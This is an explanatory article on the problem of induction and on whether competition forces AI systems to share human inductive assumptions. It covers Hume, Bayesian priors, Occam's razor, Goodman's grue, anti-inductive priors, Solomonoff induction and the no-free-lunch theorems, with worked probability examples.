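# Does competitive selection force capable AI systems to share human inductive assumptions?

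## What are inductive assumptions?

An inductive assumption is anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its observations equally well. A learner here is any system that uses past observations to predict or act in new cases, such as an animal, a person or a neural network. People make many such assumptions without noticing. For example, they expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it nourished them yesterday, and they think simple explanations are more likely to be right than complicated ones. Philosophers have long asked what could justify these assumptions. A separate question is why people make them, and a common answer is that creatures with very different assumptions did not survive. If that answer is right, and if it also holds for other kinds of competition, then AI systems that have survived competition should share at least some human assumptions,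 though it is much less clear which ones and how many.

### Hume's problem

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why it is puzzling. Bread has nourished a person in the past, so the person expects a new loaf with the same colour and consistency to nourish them too. Hume asked what argument could support this expectation, and he thought there were only two possible kinds.

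Predictions from experience presuppose that the future will conform to the past, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Demonstrative arguments, the kind mathematicians use, cannot establish this principle. They prove only conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. For example, anyone can imagine trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Arguments from experience, such as the argument that predicting from the past has worked so far, are circular because they already presuppose the principle.

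Hume thought people could not stop making inductions, because these inferences come from custom, not reasoning. After seeing flame and heat together many times, we automatically expect one when we see the other. He argued that people grow confident only after many similar cases, whereas reasoning should reach the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred identical ones. Infants and animals also learn from experience, and a child can learn to avoid candles after a burn without working through a subtle proof. Hume came close to an evolutionary explanation a century before Darwin, although he had no mechanism to explain how an instinct for induction arose. He wrote that expecting like effects from like causes is so essential to human subsistence that nature would more wisely secure it by "some instinct or mechanical tendency" than leave it to slow and fallible reason.

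### Priors and the urn

Probability theory offers an exact way to write an inductive assumption down. The learner begins with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. When evidence E arrives, it revises the probability of each hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior.

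Bayes' rule specifies how to revise beliefs given new evidence, but not which beliefs to start with. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an urn of red and white balls to illustrate how much depends on those starting beliefs. Nine draws have produced 3 red balls and 6 white ones, and the question is how likely the next ball is to be red.

One learner believes that the urn-maker picked a number θ at random between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and that every ball is red with probability θ. The likelihood of the nine draws is then proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁶. Values of θ near one third gain weight, and values near 1 lose almost all of theirs. The average of θ under the posterior is

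∫θ⁴(1 − θ)⁶ dθ ÷ ∫θ³(1 − θ)⁶ dθ = 4/11

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of another red, after n reds in N draws, as (n + 1)/(N + 2). A different learner believes that the urn began with 10 red and 10 white balls and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. In that case 7 red and 4 white balls remain, and the answer is 7/11. The two learners saw the same balls and made no mistake in applying Bayes' rule, yet one now bets against red and the other bets on it.

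An earlier essay, Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007), has a similar example with ten balls, no replacement, and three reds in the first three draws.

| What the learner believes about the urn | Chance that the first ball is red | Chance that the fourth is red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds 5 red and 5 white balls | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Each ball is red with the same unknown probability, all values being equally likely | 1/2 | 4/5 |
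| Each ball is red with a known probability of 1/4, independently of the others | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Before any balls are drawn, the learners in the top two rows give the same probability to red on each draw. They give different probabilities to whole sequences of draws, and that difference determines what each of them learns. The learner in the bottom row learns nothing from the draws, because it assumes that each ball carries no information about the rest. Anyone who tries to avoid assumptions by treating all sequences as equally probable also learns nothing. Ten draws can come out in 1,024 ways. If all of them are equally probable, then after nine draws two remain, one ending in red and one in white, so the probability of red on the tenth draw is still one half.

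Machine-learning researchers call a learner's inductive assumptions its inductive bias. According to Yudkowsky, Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* defines this as the assumptions that, if added to the data, would make the learner's outputs logical deductions. A program that sees one white swan and predicts that every other swan will be white behaves as if it assumed that all swans are the same colour. "Bias" does not imply a fault here. Probabilities must sum to one, so a prior that favours some sequences makes others less probable. The learner improves faster than it would without the bias if the favoured sequences occur, but learns slowly or in the wrong direction if they don't.

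Laplace defended the uniform prior by the Principle of Indifference, under which hypotheses deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the possibilities can be divided up in many ways, and the probabilities depend on the division. Equal probability for all possible widths of a square, for instance, means unequal probability for its possible areas. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for an a priori argument for the correct prior, and that on the subjectivist view no prior is unreasonable in itself. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a family of rules that includes Laplace's, in which the chance of red is (n + k)/(N + 2k) for some positive number k. Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's 4/11 for the nine draws. A learner who gives the draws less weight, with k at 10, gets 13/29, or about 0.45. The probability calculus does not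 determine which answer is right. So the Bayesian method does not escape Hume's problem, though it does make the unproved assumption explicit in the choice of prior.

### Simplicity

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the formula 2n. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) gives another formula, n⁴ − 10n³ + 35n² − 48n + 24, which also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 34. The product (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) is zero for the first four values of n, so adding a multiple of it to 2n keeps the fit perfect and can make the fifth number anything. Both formulas produce the observed numbers with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1, and under Bayes' rule the data leave the odds between the formulas unchanged. The preference for 10 must therefore come from something other than these four numbers.

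The usual name for that preference is Occam's razor: among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, the simpler is the more likely. Making it exact takes a measure of simplicity, and the best-known candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. Here are two strings of 32 characters:

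`abababababababababababababababab`

`k4w0zq7h7m1xbt9e3vjc0uq8rn2yfd5g`

In Python, `print("ab"*16)` produces the first string and is only 14 characters long. The second string has no evident pattern, so the obvious program quotes it in full and is 41 characters long. Most strings are like the second. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten digits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten digits or more. Observations that compress well are therefore rare among all possible observations, and a learner that favours simple hypotheses assumes that its own observations will be among them. By this measure, a prior follows Occam's razor if it gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter programs. The measure is not wholly neutral, because program lengths depend on the choice of programming language.

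### Grue

The principle that the future will resemble the past leaves open in which respects it will do so. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with an invented colour word, "grue". Burke's *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction* defines an object as grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald found to be green before the date is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald found afterwards. Someone who expects that emerald to be blue also expects the future to resemble the past, because the emerald would be grue like the earlier ones. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this alone is no reason to reject the word,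 because "green" would also need a date in its definition for people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that Goodman could find no better reason to favour "green" than its entrenchment in the way people already classify and justify things, which might be a historical accident.

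The problem also arises with ordinary words. Burke mentions the whale, which people long counted as a fish because they attended to too narrow a range of its features. They based their inductions on the wrong category, even though its definition didn't involve a date.

### Four things that two learners can share

To say that an animal or a machine "reasons as people do" may mean any of several things, and an argument for one of them can leave the others untouched. Two learners might have in common:

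- the expectation that patterns continue, so that an event becomes more credible the more often it has happened;
- a preference for simplicity, so that of two hypotheses with an equal fit the simpler gets more probability;
- the same measure of simplicity, so that they agree on which hypothesis is the simpler one;
- the same concepts and methods, meaning the categories into which they sort the world and the procedures by which they reach conclusions.

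The learner that uses Laplace's rule expects patterns to continue, since each red ball it sees raises the probability it gives to the next one being red. It has no preference for simplicity, because it gives a simple proportion such as one half no more weight than 0.4973. A speaker of "green" and a speaker of "grue" may both favour the simplest hypothesis but disagree about which hypothesis is simplest. Learners that agree on how to measure simplicity could still differ in their concepts and methods. For example, two astronomers could rank the same theories in the same order while one works from tables of past observations and the other from the geometry of orbits.

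Concepts belong on the list as a separate item partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. In a case Buckner describes, a change too faint for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers attributed such errors to noise that the networks had picked up from their training images. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) then found that networks trained only on adversarial images could classify new, natural images well, so the features people cannot see evidently carry predictive information. Buckner leaves open whether these features are real properties of the things in the pictures or artefacts of this kind of network. Either way, a network can successfully extend patterns from old cases to new ones even when no person would notice those patterns.

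### The evolutionary thesis

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave a biological answer to Goodman's puzzle. He argued that people find green things alike, but not grue things, because noticing green things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind." *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* makes a similar conjecture about why people prefer 2n to the longer formula, in a discussion it presents as light.

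Yudkowsky applied the idea to priors. He wrote that some possible minds think simpler theories are less likely to be correct (anti-Occamian priors), and some think an event is less likely the more often it has happened (anti-Laplacian priors). He claimed that in the actual world, natural selection "would have quickly eliminated" brains with such unhelpful priors. Whether such a mind could be consistent is a separate question.

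Both statements are about extreme cases. Quine's creatures are always wrong, and Yudkowsky's reverse the ordinary preferences. It does not follow that the survivors agree on a measure of simplicity, let alone on concepts. Quine held that the innate human sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, but that it changes and multiplies as a person matures, and that science moves away from it towards kinds that theories pick out. If one species can use several systems of kinds, survival alone has not forced it to use only one.

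Evolution doesn't answer Hume either. Selection acts on past results, and expecting past winners to keep winning is another induction. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes a regress in which people learn their priors over a lifetime, this learning requires a prior at birth, and the evolution that supplied that prior is also an inductive procedure. It also imagines creatures that must guess the values of an unknown function, where each value is one of m possibilities. On day n, only those that get all of the first n values right survive and reproduce. If mutation spread the guesses evenly, only one in m survivors would get the next value right, despite their perfect records. Real mutations act on genes, and the development that turns genes into behaviour has its own regularities, so real organisms' guesses need not be spread evenly, but survivors will do better than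 chance only if something besides selection favours the patterns that continue to hold.

Yudkowsky accepts that this reasoning is circular. He offers natural selection as a causal account of how brains came to work tolerably well, and we can examine that account only with the brains we have. He does not expect it to persuade someone who starts with no assumptions. A causal account is enough for predicting what other learners will be like. It takes for granted that the world is regular and explains which learners last in it.

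Natural selection is only one process that might do the sorting. Markets move money from traders who forecast badly to those who forecast well. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its score on examples or tasks. Developers choose which AI systems to build on and release, and users choose which to keep using.

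## Could a mind that expects patterns to break be consistent?

Yudkowsky's anti-Laplacian prior makes a learner anti-inductive, so that it expects patterns to break, while his anti-Occamian prior makes a learner distrust simple hypotheses. The rules of probability allow the first without restriction and the second up to a limit too remote to matter in practice. The absence of such minds therefore needs another explanation, such as natural selection.

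### Laplace's rule turned upside down

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another red ball after n reds in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Swapping the chances of red and white gives an inverted rule, under which the chance of another red is 1/(n + 2). Both learners start at one half. After nine reds, Laplace's learner gives 10/11 to a tenth and the inverted learner gives 1/11. The probability of ten reds in a row is the product of the ten successive chances:

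Laplace's rule: 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

Inverted rule: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × … × 1/11 = 1/39,916,800

An unbroken run is the worst case for the inverted learner. When both colours turn up, it assigns red a probability of (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) after n reds in N draws, so it gives higher probability to sequences where the colours keep evening out.

| Ten draws | Laplace's rule | Inverted rule |
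|---|---|---|
| All red | 1/11 | 1/39,916,800 |
| Red and white alternately | 1/2,772 | 1/462 |

Each learner's probabilities for the 1,024 possible sequences add up to one, so neither contradicts itself. They differ only in which sequences they treat as more likely.

The inverted rule is correct for an urn that starts with one red ball and one white, if each ball drawn is put back with an extra ball of the opposite colour. After n reds in N draws, the urn holds N − n + 1 red balls out of N + 2, so the chance of drawing red next is the one the inverted rule gives. This is Friedman's urn, which *Urn-driven random walks* (2025) describes as a case of "opposite reinforcement". In Pólya's urn the extra ball has the same colour as the one drawn, and the result is Laplace's rule. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (Alves, 2025) proves that when the two procedures are mixed, the share of each colour still tends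 to one half, as long as each step has a fixed positive chance of following Friedman's.

Drawing balls from an urn without replacement has a similar effect, and *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* applies this to the sunrise. If someone is certain that a barrel holds a limited number of "Yes" slips and that each sunrise uses one up, each sunrise should make them slightly less confident that the sun will rise again.

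Requiring probabilities to be exchangeable over an endless sequence would rule these priors out. Exchangeable probabilities depend on how many reds and whites a sequence contains but not on their order. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a learner with such probabilities over an endless sequence reasons as if every ball had the same unknown chance of being red. For this learner, a red ball never makes the next red less likely. The inverted learner's probabilities are not exchangeable, since it gives 1/8 to red, red, white but 1/6 to red, white, red, where Laplace's learner gives 1/12 to both. (The barrel fails the requirement for a different reason, which is that its slips run out.) The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, objects that nothing in the probability calculus requires exchangeability. A person may begin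 by being confident, for no reason, of seeing 100 black ravens and then a white one. After 100 black ravens, Bayes' rule will leave that person confident that the next is white.

### Why bets do not expose it

The best-known argument for obeying the rules of probability is that someone who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a person's degree of belief in a statement is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives an example with one roll of a die, shown here with prices added. Someone values a ticket on 3 at 20 cents, a ticket on 6 at 20 cents, and a ticket on "3 or 6" at 30 cents. A bookmaker sells them the two single-number tickets for 40 cents in total and buys the combined one for 30 cents. Whatever the die shows, the ticket payouts cancel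 out and the person loses 10 cents.

Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti connected such bets to the probability axioms. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their degrees of belief break those axioms.

By that converse, no Dutch book can be made against the inverted learner. After ten reds, it would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the eleventh ball is red for a little over 8 cents. If the urn contains only red balls, the learner loses almost 92 cents on this sale, after losing money on the previous ten. But a Dutch book requires a loss in every possible outcome, and the rules of the bet allowed for a white ball on each draw. If the draws came from Friedman's urn, the price would be fair and Laplace's learner would overpay for the ticket.

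Another version of the argument, for bets spread over time, penalises people who revise their beliefs other than by conditioning on the evidence. The inverted learner passes this test too, because the probability it gives to an eleventh red after seeing ten is the probability it initially gave to eleven reds divided by the probability it initially gave to ten.

Schwarz still thinks such a reasoner is irrational, and that explaining why is the real problem of induction. He suspects that the American philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose position he is criticising, would see no objective fault in it. For predicting what minds exist, it is enough that such a reasoner can be coherent.

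### Can complexity count in a hypothesis's favour?

Anti-Occamian priors face an obstacle that anti-inductive learners do not, because no prior over infinitely many rival hypotheses can keep giving more probability to longer ones for ever. Suppose that no two of the hypotheses can both be true, and that each takes a finite number of symbols to write down. Their probabilities can add up to no more than one. If a hypothesis H has a probability of one in a thousand, then at most 1,000 hypotheses, counting H, can be at least that probable. Every hypothesis longer than the longest of these is less probable than H. The same reasoning works for any hypothesis with a probability above zero.

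*A proof of Occam's razor* requires only a finite vocabulary, a whole-number score for complexity, and finitely many hypotheses with each score. As Qiaochu Yuan notes in a comment on *Against Occam's Razor*, "complexity" here can mean anything. One reader of the proof suggested scoring hypotheses by their date of publication, which would favour the idea that the earth stands on a whale, a turtle and an elephant. Because the argument supports every such ordering equally, it gives no reason to prefer the human one.

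It also has very little force at any finite length. Let N be 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and rank the N simplest hypotheses from simplest to most complex. Divide 99 per cent of the probability among them in proportion to rank, and spread the remaining 1 per cent over all the other hypotheses. This prior is coherent, and among the first N hypotheses the more complex is always the more probable. A reply to Yuan's comment points out that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe. With N this large, nobody would ever reach the point where the order has to reverse. Evidence would help little, because the odds of the simplest hypothesis relative to the Nth would have to double more than 10¹⁰⁰ times before the two were equally probable.

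A learner can be anti-inductive without being anti-Occamian, and vice versa. The inverted learner favours strict alternation of red and white, which a very short program can print. Another learner might think that every ball has the same unknown chance of being red, a number with between one and four decimal places, and give more probability to numbers with more decimals. This learner finds 0.4973 more credible than 0.5, contrary to Occam's razor, yet each red ball still raises its estimate of the chance that the next will be red.

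### A world that does the opposite

One way to describe a world in which trust in simplicity always fails is to start from an ideal predictor that applies Occam's razor, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of binary digits using every program that might be printing them. A program p digits long gets the weight 2⁻ᵖ, so each extra digit halves the weight. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. After seeing x, the predictor gives a probability of M(x1)/M(x) that the next digit is 1.

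Now suppose the world sets each digit to 0 if the predictor gives 1 a chance above one half, and to 1 otherwise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call the result the M-adversarial sequence. It is well defined, because M(x) is a definite number for every x, but no program can print it. If a program 1,000 digits long did, M would give every opening stretch of the sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the weight of that program alone. But the predictor gives each digit that occurs a chance of at most one half, so it gives the first 1,001 digits at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. These bounds contradict each other, and the same argument works for a program of any length.

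The rule behind the sequence is simple enough to state in one sentence, but the predictor cannot learn it because its hypotheses are all programs, and no program can carry out the rule. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson notes that a more powerful predictor, equipped with an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle), could predict such a sequence perfectly. That predictor would have an adversarial sequence of its own, and Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the argument repeats at every higher level.

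For any learner that can run on a computer, a program can generate a world that defeats it by calculating what the learner expects and printing something else. Hilary Putnam published this version of the argument in 1963 as an objection to Carnap, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) calls it a "beautiful 'diagonal argument'". Against Laplace's learner, with ties going to white, the program prints white, red, white, red and so on. Against the inverted learner it prints white for ever, which is the most regular world there is. The argument doesn't settle how learners compare on average over all possible worlds. Financial markets are somewhat similar, since traders who find a pattern tend to remove it by trading on it.

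### Does failure count in its favour?

Yudkowsky joked that anti-inductive minds, when asked why they keep priors that never seem to work, reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Chris Leong's *Anti-induction and Self-Reinforcement* analyzes the joke using an example in which a screen always shows the letter A and an anti-inductive agent expects B. Each new A makes the agent more confident of B, even though its guesses keep failing. Its confidence grows because it applies its rule only to the letters. If it also applied the rule to the rule's own record, a run of correct guesses would be a reason to abandon the rule.

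After 98 reds, a learner that is certain of the inverted rule believes it has seen a freakish run of luck, during which 98 extra white balls went into the urn. Unlike in the joke, its own record of failure plays no part in its reasoning, because it has no rival hypothesis for the record to support and Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of exactly one. Theorems about how shared evidence leads learners to agree do not help here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Gaifman and Snir, which applies to learners who give probability zero to the same statements. That condition fails here because the inverted learner is certain that the long-run share of red will be exactly one half, while Laplace's learner gives that exact value probability zero.

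Even a slight doubt about the inverted rule changes the learner's predictions. Suppose it gives one chance in a million to Laplace's rule and the rest to the inverted rule. After n reds, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of Laplace's rule by 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. The probability the learner gives to another red is about 0.31 after nine reds, 0.74 after ten and 0.93 after twelve. If it had started with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, seventy reds would have made Laplace's rule the more probable one. So a Bayesian who gives any weight to a rival rule like this cannot do what the joke describes, because a method that keeps giving low probability to what happens loses credibility to one that gives it more.

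Sterkenburg gives a general bound on how much a learner can lose by starting out badly. A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a learner averages several predictors and gives one of them a starting weight of w, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w, on any sequence of any length. With logarithms to base 2, a learner that gives a predictor a starting weight of one in a million falls at most 20 bits behind it. A learner that is certain of the inverted rule falls about 22 bits behind Laplace's learner after ten reds, and about 525 bits behind after a hundred.

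A cleverer anti-inductive mind would avoid hypotheses that the data count against. It might expect red up to today and white from tomorrow, which fits everything so far, and if tomorrow is red, move the expected change to the day after. But it must divide its probability among all these dates in advance. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to red continuing forever. Then the probability it assigned in advance to the run so far can never fall below one in a million. That probability at least halves each time the mind gives the next red a chance of one half or less and red comes up. In an endless run of reds, it can therefore give the next red such a low chance at most nineteen times.

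Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, prove that any coherent believer who gives a pattern positive probability will, after enough data that fit it, become almost certain that it will hold for the next k steps, however large k is. The probability that the first t outcomes fit the pattern never rises as t grows, and it never drops below the probability of the whole pattern, so it levels off above zero. The chance that the next k outcomes also fit is the probability for the first t + k outcomes divided by the probability for the first t, so it approaches one. Becoming convinced that the pattern will hold forever also requires countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way.

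None of this limits how long learning takes, since a pattern with a smaller starting probability takes longer to learn. A predictor that gave positive probability to every computable pattern would eventually learn each of them, but Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to show that no computer could run it. Any learner that a computer can run must fail on some computable patterns, and coherence does not determine which ones.

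## Do the no-free-lunch theorems make all assumptions equal?

Putnam's argument doesn't show how learners compare on average over all possible worlds. Two of the no-free-lunch theorems show that they perform equally well on average in supervised learning, where a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and must label the rest. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems on which one has the lower error as problems on which the other does. If these theorems describe the world we live in, no learner's assumptions give it an advantage that selection could act on.

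### A proof with three inputs

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. Whatever labels it sees, exactly two of the eight labellings match them, and those two differ only in the label of C, so any guess is right for just one of them. The learner might see any of four pairs of labels, so every learner guesses right for exactly four of the eight labellings.

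How the learner arrives at its guess makes no difference. For example, two learners might each choose between the hypotheses "every label is 0" and "every label is 1". The best-fit learner chooses the hypothesis that agrees more with A and B, and the worst-fit learner chooses the one that agrees less. If the hypotheses fit equally well, the best-fit learner chooses "every label is 0" and the worst-fit learner chooses "every label is 1".

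| True labels of A, B, C | Best-fit learner's guess for C | Worst-fit learner's guess for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Both columns contain four correct guesses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. For any unseen input and any label, exactly one in k of these labellings gives that input that label.

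The proof scores only guesses about unseen inputs. If the score included A and B as well, a learner that remembered their labels would beat one that forgot them. The proof also scores each guess as either right or wrong. Under log loss, learners no longer all tie, and the best one ignores the data and always gives each label a probability of one half. Its loss is exactly one bit per label, and any other probability gives a higher loss when averaged over the two possible labels.

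The same is true of sequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any fixed rule for guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Similarly, Laplace's learner and the inverted learner will both average five correct guesses over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten draws if each guesses the colour it considers more probable and has a fixed rule for ties.

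### Every learner fails at something

A standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a weaker result, also called a no-free-lunch theorem, that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error above one quarter on some task, while another learner has an expected error of zero on the same task.

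This result involves no averaging and doesn't imply that learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite theorems by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences. In some of these, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no learner is best. They think the no-free-lunch theorems establish the weaker claim that no learner working from data alone is universal. The claim that all learners are equivalent needs an additional premise about how to weigh the possible worlds.

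### What the even average assumes

Counting all eight labellings equally is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label, so there is nothing to learn, as with equally probable sequences of draws from an urn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that someone who made this assumption about the colour of the sky would, after a thousand years of blue, think green as likely as blue tomorrow. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, an early reply to Schaffer, shows that the conservation law is true but relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

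Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies ever assuming that the universe is like this. He argues that saying real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't help unless one also says how, because a different uneven distribution would favour a different algorithm. He adds that algorithms also tie when one averages evenly over all possible priors instead of over all problems. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this makes the same assumption at a higher level. If an event has an unknown chance p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 counts equally, the expected chance is ∫p dp = 1/2, the same as for the fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who gives no reason to weigh possible worlds evenly, or to think that anything in nature assigns them probabilities.

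Schurz has the stronger argument, but Wolpert is right that an uneven distribution alone is not enough to make some learners better than others. Suppose A and B always have the same label and C's label is a coin toss. The distribution is uneven because four of the eight possible labellings never occur, but every learner that has seen A and B still guesses C correctly half the time. A learner can gain only if the labels it has seen are informative about those it hasn't. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that all algorithms perform equally well under some uneven distributions with certain symmetries.

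Experience with earlier problems doesn't help a learner choose between assumptions either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating each whole problem as a single data point. In the toy case, a learner that knows all three labels of one problem faces a second problem with three new inputs. There are 64 possible pairs of labellings, and all eight labellings of the second problem remain possible whatever the first was. If every pair counts equally, assumptions that worked on the first problem do no better than others, on average, on the second.

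### Random labels don't compress

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use compression to explain why learning fails in a coin-toss world. Their classifiers assign a probability to each possible label for an input. If a classifier gives high probability to the true labels, anyone who has it can use those probabilities to store the labels in less space. But random labels can hardly ever be compressed by much, so the classifier's own program almost always takes up at least about as much space as it saves on the labels.

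Their Theorem 3.1 makes this exact. Take n data points with labels drawn evenly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average log loss per label, in natural logarithms. A classifier that gives all classes the same probability has a loss of ln C. K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. For example, with a million labels from two classes, a classifier 10,000 bits long, and δ = 0.001, the loss is at least 0.686 if we ignore c, compared with 0.693 for giving both classes equal probability.

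This is harsher than the toy case in one respect, since it applies even to labels the classifier has already seen. A classifier much shorter than the data cannot fit random labels, let alone predict new ones. But Goldblum and colleagues compressed the real labels of most datasets they tried, so those labels are extremely unlikely to have come from coin tosses.

### Weighting problems by simplicity

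In the toy case, a small change to the probabilities breaks the tie. If the two constant labellings, all 0 and all 1, have probability 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, the best-fit learner guesses C correctly with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and the worst-fit learner with probability 1/3. If instead the constant labellings never occur and the other six are equally likely, the scores are reversed, so which learner does better depends on the distribution.

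Lattimore and Hutter proved that Solomonoff's universal prior, rescaled to add up to one, also favours some learners over others. In their proof, the inputs are all strings of n binary digits, and the learner sees the labels of all but k of them. Their algorithm guesses 1 for the remaining inputs if every label so far has been 1. Otherwise, it makes a constant guess that errs at most half the time on average. For large enough n, its expected error is below one half. A short program can print 1s for ever, so the probability of the labelling with 1 everywhere stays above a fixed positive level as n grows, while the labellings that differ from it only among the last k inputs become less and less probable. The advantage comes from this single pattern, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

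They also show how a preference for simplicity can mislead. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the label of each is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will see only the label 0. The simplest hypothesis is then probably that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. Choosing the training examples at random makes such a sample very unlikely. So even when the true rule is simple, a learner's success depends on how its training examples are chosen.

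### Algorithms that take a model as input

The theorems imply that a learner that picks the best-fitting hypothesis does no better on average than one that picks the worst-fitting, yet learning theory recommends fitting the data well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by pointing out that the algorithms need more than data. Bayes' rule also needs a prior, and a procedure that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors needs a set of hypotheses to pick from. They call this additional input a model, and they argue that the reasonable standard for such an algorithm is to do as well as possible with whatever model it receives.

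For picking the best-fitting hypothesis from a finite set F, they give a guarantee. If n examples come independently from the same source, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019, or two percentage points. Picking the worst-fitting hypothesis has a mirror-image guarantee, which puts its expected error within two points of the worst in the set. Anyone who trusts the set at all therefore has a reason to choose good fit over bad.

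This is consistent with the tie. When coin tosses determine the labels of a very large number of inputs, almost any hypothesis chosen in advance is wrong about half the time. The best and worst of 1,000 such hypotheses then have nearly the same error rate, so it hardly matters which one a learner ends up with.

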